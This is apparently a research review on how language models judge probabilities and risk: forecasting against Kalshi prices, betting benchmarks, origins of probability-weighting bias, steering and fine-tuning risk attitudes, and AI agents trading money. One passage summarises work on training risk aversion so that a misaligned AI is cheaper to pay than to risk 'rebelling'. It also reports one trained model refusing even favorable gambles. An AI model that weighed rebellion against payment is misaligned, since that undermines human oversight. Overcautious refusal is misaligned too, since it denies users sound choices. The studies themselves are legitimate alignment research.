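In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models to estimate the chances of events on 150 Kalshi markets, at five points in each market's life, without showing them the market price. They scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and scored the market's price the same way. With web search, seven of the ten models beat the market when its price was between 40 and 60 cents. When the price was within 10 cents of zero or $1, meaning traders thought one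 outcome very unlikely, every model did much worse than the market. Claude Opus 4.5's error was 69% larger than the market's, GPT-5.2's 107% larger, and the worst model's 168% larger.

Errors this large imply that all ten models often gave the unlikely outcome a higher chance than the market did. If a model always gave it a lower chance, the model's squared error would be smaller than the market's whenever the outcome didn't happen. When it did happen, the market's squared error would be at least 0.9² = 0.81 and the model's at most 1. The model's total error could then be at most 1/0.81 times the market's, or 23% larger, and all ten models were well past that limit.

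Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 points in 81 of 254 cases in this group. When one outcome is priced below 10 cents, a gap that large means the forecast gave that outcome a higher probability than the market did. The unlikely outcome happened in about one in five of these 81 cases, whereas the prices implied fewer than one in ten. The forecasts therefore seem to have contained some information, but the probabilities they gave to unlikely outcomes were far too high. The evidence is thin, because several of the 81 forecasts may come from the same market at different times.

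Calibration studies, which compare forecasts with outcomes, often find that language models are overconfident, which would make them underestimate longshots. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) finds overconfidence mainly on events that the models consider likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the actual frequencies up to about 70%, a range that includes every longshot, and much too high above it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the selected models were better calibrated than the market on 1,367 events.

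A forecaster whose errors are merely random would produce both kinds of result. Its forecasts for events that really are unlikely would be too high on average, because a 2% chance leaves little room to guess too low. But the events it rates as unlikely would include many whose chances it has underestimated. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri grouped events by the market's estimate, while calibration studies group them by the model's. Neither result shows a general tendency to inflate small chances, and a model that knows less than the traders should give less extreme forecasts anyway.

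The 2026 football World Cup allowed a comparison of language models and the market on equal information. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models search the web before each of the 104 matches, then forecast the chances of a win for either team or a draw. All four were underconfident. The outcome each model thought most likely happened more often than it predicted, so it gave the other two outcomes too high a chance. Market prices were underconfident too. Teams priced at about a 48% chance of winning won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%. Surprises may have been rare in this tournament.

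News can push a model's forecast toward an unlikely event. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines suggesting such tariffs were likely, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65, and was wrong. The paper presents this as an example of a recurring error but doesn't measure how often it happens with improbable events.

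### Do models pay too much when they know the odds?

In earlier results on stated odds, current reasoning models mostly choose by expected value, so there is little reason to expect them to overbet longshots. But nobody has published the prices that models will pay for a series of lottery tickets with a 5%, 1% or smaller chance of winning.

The closest test is a blog experiment by kosti, *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, in which a player rolls a fair 1,024-sided die. Bet A pays $50 if the number is prime, and bet B pays a varying amount if it isn't. The die has 172 primes, so bet A wins 16.8% of the time and has an expected value of $8.40. Bet B has a higher expected value when it pays more than $10.09. The prompt told the models to maximize their expected winnings and to answer with one letter and no reasoning.

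A model that switches to bet B when it pays b dollars acts as if the chance of a prime were b / (50 + b). GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 switched too late, as if primes were more common than they are, which is the direction of the longshot bias. Claude Sonnet 4 erred much further the other way. It chose the likely bet at almost any payoff, as if the chance of a prime were about 0.01%. It would therefore give up $8.40 on average for about half a cent.

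When kosti asked the models directly for the chance of a prime, they all gave answers close to the right one, so the switching points don't measure what the models knew. Claude Sonnet 4 may have favored the safer bet, or it may have favored the letter B, which always labeled the likely bet in the prompt. A 17% chance also isn't much of a longshot. Still, the experiment shows that a model's stated probability can be a poor guide to its bets when it answers immediately.

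### Betting against a real market

A small forecasting error can lead a bettor with no taste for risk to favor longshots. Suppose a bookmaker keeps about 5% and a model overestimates every outcome's chance by 2 percentage points. An underdog with a 20% chance pays 4.76 times the stake. The model estimates 22%, which gives an expected profit of 4.8 cents per dollar. A favorite with a 55% chance pays 1.73 times the stake. The model estimates 57%, which still gives an expected loss of about a cent per dollar, so it bets only on the underdog.

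*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 29 models forecast 324 Japanese horse races without seeing the odds. A fixed rule then bet on each model's top pick if the forecast made the bet look profitable, usually staking 1% of the bankroll. The models therefore did not choose the bets or the stakes. All 29 lost money on average, between 3% and 68% of the bankroll. The racing association keeps about 20% of the money staked.

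Nine models each forecast horse races in two ways, by writing a program and by judging each race directly. With both methods, the horses that the betting rule selected won less often than each model had predicted. When GLM-5.3-Flash forecast race by race, it gave its selected horses an average chance of 16.8%, but only 5.2% of them won. Of the money bet on these forecasts, 60% went on horses with payouts of at least ten times the stake, compared with 28% when the same model wrote a program. The loss was nearly the same with equal stakes on every bet, so the choice of horses caused it.

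Selection explains much of this. If forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, a rule that bets only when the forecast beats the odds will select the ones that are too high. Seven of the nine models underestimated their top picks' chances when they forecast race by race, but still overestimated the chances of the ones the rule bet on.

When five models repeated the task with the odds visible, their top pick was the market's favorite in 98% to 100% of races. Without odds, their forecasts had made at least one horse look profitable in nearly every race, and betting on all of these horses would have lost 40% to 48% of the money. With odds, three of the five models' forecasts produced no such bets. But the task rewarded accurate forecasts rather than profit and charged the models for other evidence, so copying the odds was the obvious thing to do.

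In the World Cup experiment, the models could look up the odds and chose their own stakes, up to $100 a match. The table shows how often they bet against the market's favorite.

| Model | Bets | Total staked | Bets against the favorite | Return on all bets | Return on bets against the favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | 58% | −18.1% | −24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | 36% | +8.0% | −14% |
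| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | 14% | +3.7% | −12% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | 5% | +10.3% | +33% |

Claude Opus 4.8 comes closest to a human longshot bettor. It mentioned the market in every forecast, bet against the favorite more often than with it, and staked more when it was less confident. Its forecasts were nearly the same as the other models', but it turned them into bets differently. Ding and colleagues describe these bets as attempts to find value, meaning odds better than the true chance justifies. Looking for value with slightly compressed forecasts leads to bets on underdogs and draws, as the arithmetic above shows.

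Under that explanation, Claude bets carefully on imperfect forecasts, but a preference for long odds would explain the same bets, and one tournament can't show which is right. Favorites did unusually well, and betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have earned $1,041, a return of about 10%. Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market loses money for every model, but Grok made a profit on its five such bets, too few to mean much.

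Other betting benchmarks provide even less evidence about longshots. Grady and colleagues report the total return over a football season, which doesn't show whether the money went on longshots or favorites. *Prediction Arena* (2026) followed models that traded real money for a month. They lost 22.6% on average on Kalshi and only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could pick from the whole range of markets. The bias in human prices could explain the difference, but checking this would require the price of each purchase.

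### Do longshots cost too much in a market of models?

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) comes closest to an answer. Maresca ran simulated markets in which language models traded contracts on events whose true probabilities he knew. He studied one cause of overpriced longshots, the interest traders lose by tying up money. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event ties up 20 cents per contract, while betting against it ties up 80 cents. If the market closes in two years, the trader betting against the event gives up much more interest. Fewer people therefore bet against longshots, and prices drift toward 50%.

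Extending the horizon from four days to two years moved the models' prices by 0.72 percentage points in that direction. Theory predicted about 6 points, and an earlier study of human trading found 4.7 to 10.9. Paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy. The small bias suggests that models trade closer to the true chances than people do. But Maresca's prompts gave half of the traders a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium one, which partly determined their taste for long odds. The experiment also compared horizons rather than returns on longshots and favorites.

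*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) offers indirect support. In an experiment where human traders usually produce bubbles, most models kept prices near the asset's fundamental value. The experiment used an ordinary asset with no longshots, so it can only suggest that model traders are less prone than humans to mispricing in general.

A market of models might also lack the disagreement that Whelan's explanation needs. In the World Cup experiment, all four models had the same top pick in 92% of matches. If traders share a forecast, none of them will correct its errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) is about this kind of uniformity.

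### An experiment that would settle it

The first step would be to offer a model tickets that pay $1 with stated chances from 0.1% to 99%, and find the highest price it will pay for each. Each price should be tested in a separate conversation, with the options shown in both orders. The test has to cover the whole range of chances because a love of risk could explain overpaying for any single ticket. Running it with and without reasoning would show whether calculation removes any bias.

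The next step would be to hide the odds from the model. A program can simulate horse races in which every horse's true chance is known, and print the past results that a bettor would study. In one conversation, the model estimates each horse's chance. In another, it divides $100 among the horses and must stake all of it. The benchmark is the Kelly criterion, which here means dividing the money in proportion to the true chances. If a horse has a 2% chance, the benchmark stake is $2. If the model estimates 5% and stakes $9, then $3 of the $7 excess comes from its forecast and $4 from the way it bets. Showing some models only the payoffs, and others both the payoffs and the chances, would test whether large payoffs attract models as they attract people.

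Finally, the experimenter could pool the bets of many models and let the winners share the money. If a horse with a 2% chance of winning attracts 6% of the pool, each dollar bet on it returns 33 cents on average. If a favorite with a 60% chance attracts 56%, each dollar returns $1.07. This gap in returns is the favorite-longshot bias. Comparing a pool of copies of one model with a mixed pool from several developers would show how much disagreement between models contributes to the bias.

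Simulated races also avoid the main weakness of betting benchmarks, which is luck. Betting $1 at fair odds on a 2% horse in each of 324 races gives a return with a standard error of about 39 cents per dollar. A true loss of 20 cents per dollar would be too small to detect reliably, and it would take nearly 20,000 races to reduce the standard error to 5 cents. In a simulation, the experimenter knows each horse's true chance of winning and can calculate the expected return on every bet without relying on race results.

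## Where do the biases come from, and can they be corrected?

No experiment has isolated a single cause of human-like bias in language models. The clearest finding is that training a model to reason makes its choices much more consistent. There is weaker evidence that imitating human text or learning from human feedback contributes to the biases. Prompts, steering and further training can all raise or lower the risk a model takes, but nobody has shown that any of them corrects how models weight small probabilities.

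### Imitating human text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. People wrote most of that text, so the model may pick up their habits in judging risk. Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests and answers to turn it into an assistant.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pretraining or instruction tuning matters more for a model's biases. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then scored every version on 32 biases. Versions with the same pretraining had more similar biases than versions with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which measures how cleanly a grouping separates the models and has a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by instruction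 data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore matters more, but even grouping by pretraining separates the models only weakly.

The bias closest to probability weighting was the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure thing. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores are human-like, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.17 and the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13. If models simply copied people, both scores should be positive. Most versions with swapped data kept the sign of their pretrained model. This doesn't show that human text is the cause, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size.

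### Training on human feedback

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models answered preference questions more like people. They conjecture that this is partly because developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They did not test this, and they could not have settled it by comparing their twelve models, because model generations differ in several ways. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2.

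Other studies give mixed evidence. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), an earlier paper from Itzhak's group, found that instruction tuning or human feedback introduced or strengthened biases, including the certainty effect, though OLMo's score on that effect fell from 0.00 to −0.13 with fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 models through their training, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which resembles training on human feedback because it uses pairs of better and worse answers. Neither DPO nor the reinforcement learning after it systematically changed the models' choices. This is only slight evidence against the conjecture, because it rests on three pairs of gambles.

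Fine-tuning may also reveal a bias that noise in a model's choices had hidden. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many utility functions to models' choices and tested how well the best one predicted new choices. Its accuracy rose from 70% before instruction tuning to 94% after for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 75% to 83% for Qwen2.5-7B. A bias is hard to see in erratic choices, so a bias that appears after fine-tuning need not come from the fine-tuning data.

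### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues attribute the split between conversational and reasoning models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared three open models with reasoning versions from the same family. In the table, sharpness measures how strongly choices respond to a difference in value and ranges from about 0, for random choice, to a ceiling of 1,000.

| Conversational model → reasoning version | Sharpness, gains | Sharpness, losses | Gamma |
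|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 | 0.75 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B → Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| Olmo-3-7B → Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 | 0.81 → 1.16 |

All three reasoning versions chose far more consistently. Gamma moved in no consistent direction, but three pairs of gambles can't measure it well.

Only the Qwen2.5 pair isolates the effect of training on mathematics. The other two reasoning versions learned to reason at length, probably about more than mathematics. Both Olmo versions come from the same pretrained model, and Ge and colleagues suggest that they diverge at the first stage of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to reason can evidently change its choices a great deal, even if Itzhak and colleagues are right that pretraining matters more than which ordinary instruction data a developer uses.

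Wang, Li and Chen seem to contradict this. Their fitted utility functions predicted only 74% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's choices and 60% of those of a Llama-based reasoning model. The difference may arise because some of their questions offered two gambles with the same expected value. A model that chooses by calculating expected value has no basis for choosing between them, so no utility function would predict which one it picks.

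### A human-like curve without human examples

A model can develop something like the human weighting curve without being trained on anything people wrote about risk. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50 and no prose.

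In the main version, the numbers in the sums were as common as they are in daily life. The probabilities followed how often English phrases for likelihood are used, and the amounts followed debits from British bank accounts. About 60% of these probabilities are below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly.

The team then gave the model the expected-value calculations for gambles that people had chosen between, and recorded its internal representations. A regression on these representations explained 71% of the variation in people's choices in a dataset built from about 13,000 problems. Prospect theory explained 52% and expected value 32%. The model's representations of probabilities also followed a weighting curve, with a gamma of 0.58, compared with 0.61 in Tversky and Kahneman's data. Probabilities near 50% were represented close together, while those near 0% and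 100% were spread out.

However, the choices between gambles came from a regression that the team had fitted to human choices, not from the tiny model itself. The regression had up to 960 inputs, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. Even an untrained network explained 21% of the variation. Natural frequencies also added little to the predictions, since a version trained on evenly spread numbers explained 69%. They mattered more for the curve, which looked less human in the other versions. The curve also looked less human in Llama 3 70B, so we don't know whether this mechanism operates in ordinary language models.

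Zhu and colleagues examined how a network represents numbers, while Ge and colleagues examined which gamble a model chooses. Zhu's result is compatible with what Ge found about mathematical training, because a model can represent probabilities unevenly and still do the arithmetic correctly.

Tong and colleagues explain the human curve in a related way, as the best possible reading of a noisy signal. Suppose the brain's signal for a chance p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. Log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, so the signal separates 1% from 2% better than it separates 50% from 51%. If the noise is small and every chance is equally likely beforehand, the general formula that Tong and colleagues derived puts the average error of the best estimate at about

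2σ² × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

With σ = 0.5, people would on average read a 10% chance as 13.6%, a 90% chance as 86.4% and a 50% chance correctly, which gives the inverted-S curve. Signals other than log-odds can produce this curve too. Tong and colleagues assumed no particular signal and found the same pattern of precision, highest near 0% and 100%, in people's estimates of dots, prices for lotteries and choices between gambles.

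A system with limited precision can acquire a human-like probability weighting curve without imitating people, by being most precise about probabilities near 0 and 1. So a gamma of 0.7 in a language model isn't evidence that the model copied people, but it doesn't rule that out either.

### Telling a model to be rational

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 on belief questions, though the second increase was marginally significant. Telling the models to act as real-world retail investors lowered rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

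Adding more information to the rational-investor sentence did not improve results. On the three questions based on prospect theory, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't help. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have given the model answers to copy, because it describes the answers the questions are designed to detect. The procedure may have failed because the answer format put the choice before the explanation, so the model could calculate only after it had chosen.

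Prompts can also make a model less rational. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, GPT-4o was risk neutral by default but became irrationally risk averse or risk seeking when prompts changed its personality. Openness to experience had the strongest influence, as it does in people. Wang, Li and Chen gave models a standard financial risk questionnaire, on which a higher score means more risk taking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one.

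Setting an exact degree of risk aversion this way is much harder. When Wang, Li and Chen put up to 40 sample choices by a target chooser into the prompt, the models' choices came no closer to the target's. The instruction that worked best in the slot-machine experiments told the models that stopping immediately would maximize expected value.

### Steering Gemma-2-9B

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, the researchers who built the arithmetic model also tried changing Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, from the inside.

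They first had Gemma choose repeatedly between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The gamble it chose stayed for the next round and was paired with a new one with random probabilities. The gambles it chose most often over 3,000 rounds showed its preferences. They then recorded Gemma's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was, and used a regression to find the steering direction, which is the pattern of activations that best predicted those preferences.

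Adding the direction made Gemma take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The test used four choices: an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $5, and the same two with losses instead of gains. A direction computed from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on these choices.

When plotted in a triangle of three-prize gambles, Gemma's preferences matched neither expected utility nor prospect theory. Expected utility predicts that equally attractive gambles lie on straight, parallel lines, while prospect theory predicts curves that fan out. The comparison was visual, but it suggests that this model has no human-style weighting curve to correct.

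Even in a model with such a curve, a single steering direction for risk taking would be poorly suited to correcting the bias. A model that weights probabilities as people do takes too many gambles on a 5% chance of a gain and too few on an 80% chance. Correcting this requires less risk taking in the first case and more in the second, but the steering direction pushes both the same way. The direction also doesn't track expected value. In the $4,000 question, the riskier choice is better on average when the amounts are gains ($3,200 against $3,000) and worse when they are losses.

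Steering also had effects outside gambling. The same method changed how risky Gemma rated 150 activities, from bungee jumping to cheating on an exam. When steered toward risk, the model called stealing a cable TV connection a relatively minor offense. The team didn't test whether steering harmed the model's other abilities.

The method needed only about 2 hours on one graphics processor to find the directions and 50 hours for the steered runs. But it requires access to a model's weights, and trial and error to find the best layer for the intervention. It had almost no effect on the choices of the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which already took the risky option every time.

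### Training a chosen attitude to risk

Further training gives more precise control. Wang, Li and Chen generated random pairs of gambles, labeled each with the choice a target chooser would make, and trained six small open models on the labels. Trained with direct preference optimization, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched a moderately risk-averse target on 92% of new questions, a target with prospect theory's value function on 93%, and a strongly risk-seeking target on 98%. Because the targets' choices were partly random, even a perfect copy would have matched them on 94%, 95% and just under 100%.

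The risk-seeking target would value a 10% chance of $100 at about $68. The method can therefore make a model strongly risk-seeking at least as easily as it can make one cautious, and it can also give a model human-like loss aversion. The results don't show whether training can correct probability weighting, because none of the targets' published parameters includes gamma, the probability-weighting parameter. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, training changed answers about financial risk much more than answers about health, ethics, recreation or social life.

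*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) instead used DPO to match a model's choices to a user's profile, labeled risk seeking, risk neutral or risk averse. Some users might want advice that fits their tastes, but a model trained to match a user's preference for longshots may not warn against those bets.

Some researchers want to make models risk averse on purpose. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, argue that a misaligned AI that strongly prefers a modest, reliable payment would be cheaper to pay for cooperation than a risk-neutral one, which might gamble on rebelling. Their target has the utility function

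u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is in dollars. It values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38.

This target treats a 1% chance as 1%, but it puts very little value on large prizes. It values a 1% chance of $10,000 at about $1, although the average payoff is $100. Even with a human-like weight of 0.055 on that chance, the value would be less than $6. A model trained this way would turn down most longshots whether or not it distorted their odds, so the training could hide a weighting bias without removing it.

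Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of the model's character that included the attitude and gave it to a frozen copy of the model. They then trained the original, without showing it the description, to answer as that copy would. The training situations were open-ended and contained no menus of gambles with stated odds. The team tested four models on decisions in unfamiliar formats, such as a choice inside a longer document. On the two Qwen models, the best versions trained this way acted as the target would 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well.

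The training had unintended side effects. One of the Gemma models became too cautious, refusing even favorable gambles in every test that checked for the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

Correcting a model's lottery choices may do little for its advice, since those choices are a poor guide to how it handles written dilemmas. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* compared 54 models and found that their answers to standard questionnaires about risk taking did predict how risky their advice was. Similarly, people's questionnaire answers predicted which advice they preferred, while their lottery choices didn't. Anyone who trains a model on gambles should therefore also check its advice on questions such as whether to change careers.

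## What do these findings mean for delegating risky choices to AI agents?

People who hand risky choices to an AI agent should worry more about whether it takes the amount of risk they want than about whether it overweights small chances. When the newest models know the odds, they mostly choose the option with the highest expected value, and someone who bets that way repeatedly can easily go broke. Several models also become more cautious as the stakes grow or when the money belongs to a person, so a trial with small stakes can be a poor guide to what an agent will do with someone's savings.

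### What agents may do with money

The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform. An agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. An agent can also shop with a virtual credit card, up to a limit the customer sets. The service began with shares, and Robinhood said options, cryptocurrency, futures and event contracts would follow. Event contracts are bets on elections and similar outcomes, and buyers of longshots in these markets have lost heavily.

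Robinhood's disclosures leave the risk with the customer. The company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and it warns that customers may lose their whole investment. According to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*, Robinhood has since added options, and Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services. Some options are longshots, such as an option to buy a share far above its current price, which costs little and usually expires worthless.

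Regulators are still working out how to supervise such agents. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, said in its 2026 oversight report that autonomous agents need new kinds of supervision. For now, the main protection is the separate account, which caps the total loss at the deposit but doesn't limit how much of it the agent stakes on a single trade.

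### Why an unbiased agent can go broke

Suppose an agent starts with $100 and can bet any part of its money, round after round, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A correct guess wins the amount bet. Each dollar bet on heads earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximizes expected value bets everything in every round. Its average wealth after ten rounds is $619, but it has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of winning all ten and ending with $102,400, and otherwise it loses everything.

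An agent could instead try to make its money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If it stakes a share f in each round, a win multiplies its money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The average growth per round, measured in logarithms, is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.2, the stake that the Kelly criterion gives. The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds.

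| Share staked in each round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8 billion | $0 |

An agent that stakes 40% typically loses money even though the odds favor it, because recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain. A few extremely lucky runs produce the huge averages. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) points out that a gambler who stakes everything must win every bet to have any money left.

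Some reasoning models have bet almost this way. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% of their points even when their chance of winning was 60%. Starting with $100 and staking 90% of the balance on the coin each round would typically leave 47 cents after ten rounds. People don't necessarily do well either. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) gave participants $25 and 30 minutes to bet on a coin that they knew landed heads 60% of the time. About 30% of the 61 players, all young and quantitatively trained, lost everything.

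The Kelly formula gives the best stake only if the probability estimate is accurate. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, the best stake is 10%, and an agent that stakes 20% because it believes the chance is 60% won't grow its money in the long run. If the agent halves its stake to 10% as a precaution, its money still grows by about 0.5% per round when the true chance is 55%, and at three quarters of the best possible rate when the true chance is 60%. Most trading systems that use the formula therefore stake only a fraction of what it recommends, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models. Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting system for Hong Kong horse races, did the same.

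Giving an agent the right goal doesn't improve its estimates. The models that lost money on football bets already had instructions to maximize long-term growth. When Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on sports prediction and betting, it still lost money.

Long-run growth is also the wrong goal for many people. Someone who stakes 20% of their money on every flip of the 60% coin indefinitely has a 40% to 50% chance of falling to half their starting money or less at some point. A gambler with a salary may accept that risk, but someone who needs the money for a house next year may not.

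Claude Opus 5 chose a certain 6% a year for the teachers' pension fund, although the gamble it rejected had a higher average return and was worth a steady 6.9% a year by the logarithmic measure. Neither expected value nor the Kelly criterion would have led to this choice, but it is reasonable for a fund that has to pay its pensions even if its investments do badly.

### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models' attitudes to risk change with the amount of money. They asked models to choose between a sure amount, which they varied in 41 steps, and an even chance of two amounts, 50% below and 50% above the average payoff, such as $5 and $15. They then raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the risk premium, the percentage of the average payoff that a model would give up for certainty.

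| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Sure amount worth as much as the $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% | $7.6 million |

Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the leading models differ. They suggest that these models may have learned from human examples to be careful with large sums, or that safety training makes them more cautious when more is at stake.

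More caution at higher stakes can be sensible. A person with $100,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, the risk attitude for which the Kelly stake is best, should give up almost none of the average payoff for certainty when that payoff is $10, about 6% when it is $100,000 and about 13% when it is $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's premiums roughly follow this pattern. Opus 5's 5% premium at $10 is harder to defend, because it would suit someone with logarithmic utility and only $15 in savings. The game gave the models no financial circumstances, so their choices had to depend on assumptions about how much the money mattered.

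A trial with a small sum can therefore mislead. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a risk-neutral fund manager who tests a model on a small sum, likes the result and hands over the whole portfolio. The model then turns down profitable risks that it would have taken in the trial. A test in the wrong unit can mislead too. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk neutral when the prizes were tokens in a game, but gave up about 10% to avoid risk when they were a few dollars. All these choices were hypothetical, but each of the four leading models became more cautious as the amounts grew. The likely harm is lost returns rather than ruin, at least in single decisions.

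### Choosing for someone else

In a second experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose between sure amounts and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. Each model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI, and in the last two cases it had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents of six models. A value of 9.50 counts as risk neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
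|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The other three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, hardly distinguished between recipients. When the prompt added that each token was worth $10 to the person, Claude Sonnet 5 valued the gamble 0.25 tokens lower, and Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its value by another 0.67. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to the recipient or the money.

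Kimi K3 and Opus 5 may model people more accurately than GPT-5.6. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a person would value this gamble at about 7.5 tokens, close to both models' estimates and far from GPT-5.6's. If users want an agent to choose as they would, an agent that assumes they are risk neutral will often disappoint them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* argues more generally that agents that maximize expected returns will make bets that users find unacceptable.

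But copying a typical person's caution in every small choice would be expensive. Suppose an agent values a 50% chance of $200 at just under $80, as Opus 5 roughly does for a person, and must choose between that gamble and a sure $80 on 100 separate occasions. Always taking the sure amount earns $8,000. Always gambling would earn $10,000 on average and beat $8,000 about 97% of the time. The cautious agent gives up a fifth of the user's average earnings to avoid a small risk. People who make such choices one at a time may be making a mistake that an agent could help them avoid.

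When an agent makes risky choices for a user, it is hard to tell the user's preferences from their errors. Most people would agree that an agent should respect a wish to avoid large losses and shouldn't share a belief that tails is due. Probability weighting is a harder case. If a person enjoys the slim hope of a jackpot, the agent has some reason to buy the ticket. But if Tong and colleagues are right that part of the weighting is an error in perceiving the odds, the person would presumably want the agent to correct it. The agent can't tell which is true from past purchases alone, so the safer choice is to state the odds and the expected loss and let the user decide.

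### Advice that depends on one word

People who ask for investment advice usually describe themselves, and the model should use the whole description. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 do this. They invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, time horizons and attitudes to risk, and asked each model to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

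In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Clients who called themselves aggressive got shares and conservative ones got bonds, while income hardly mattered. The full-size GPT-5.4 weighted client characteristics more evenly. Web search reduced GPT-4o's dependence on risk tolerance for some kinds of investment, but not for shares. Web search also made the full-size GPT-5.4's portfolios for different clients more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

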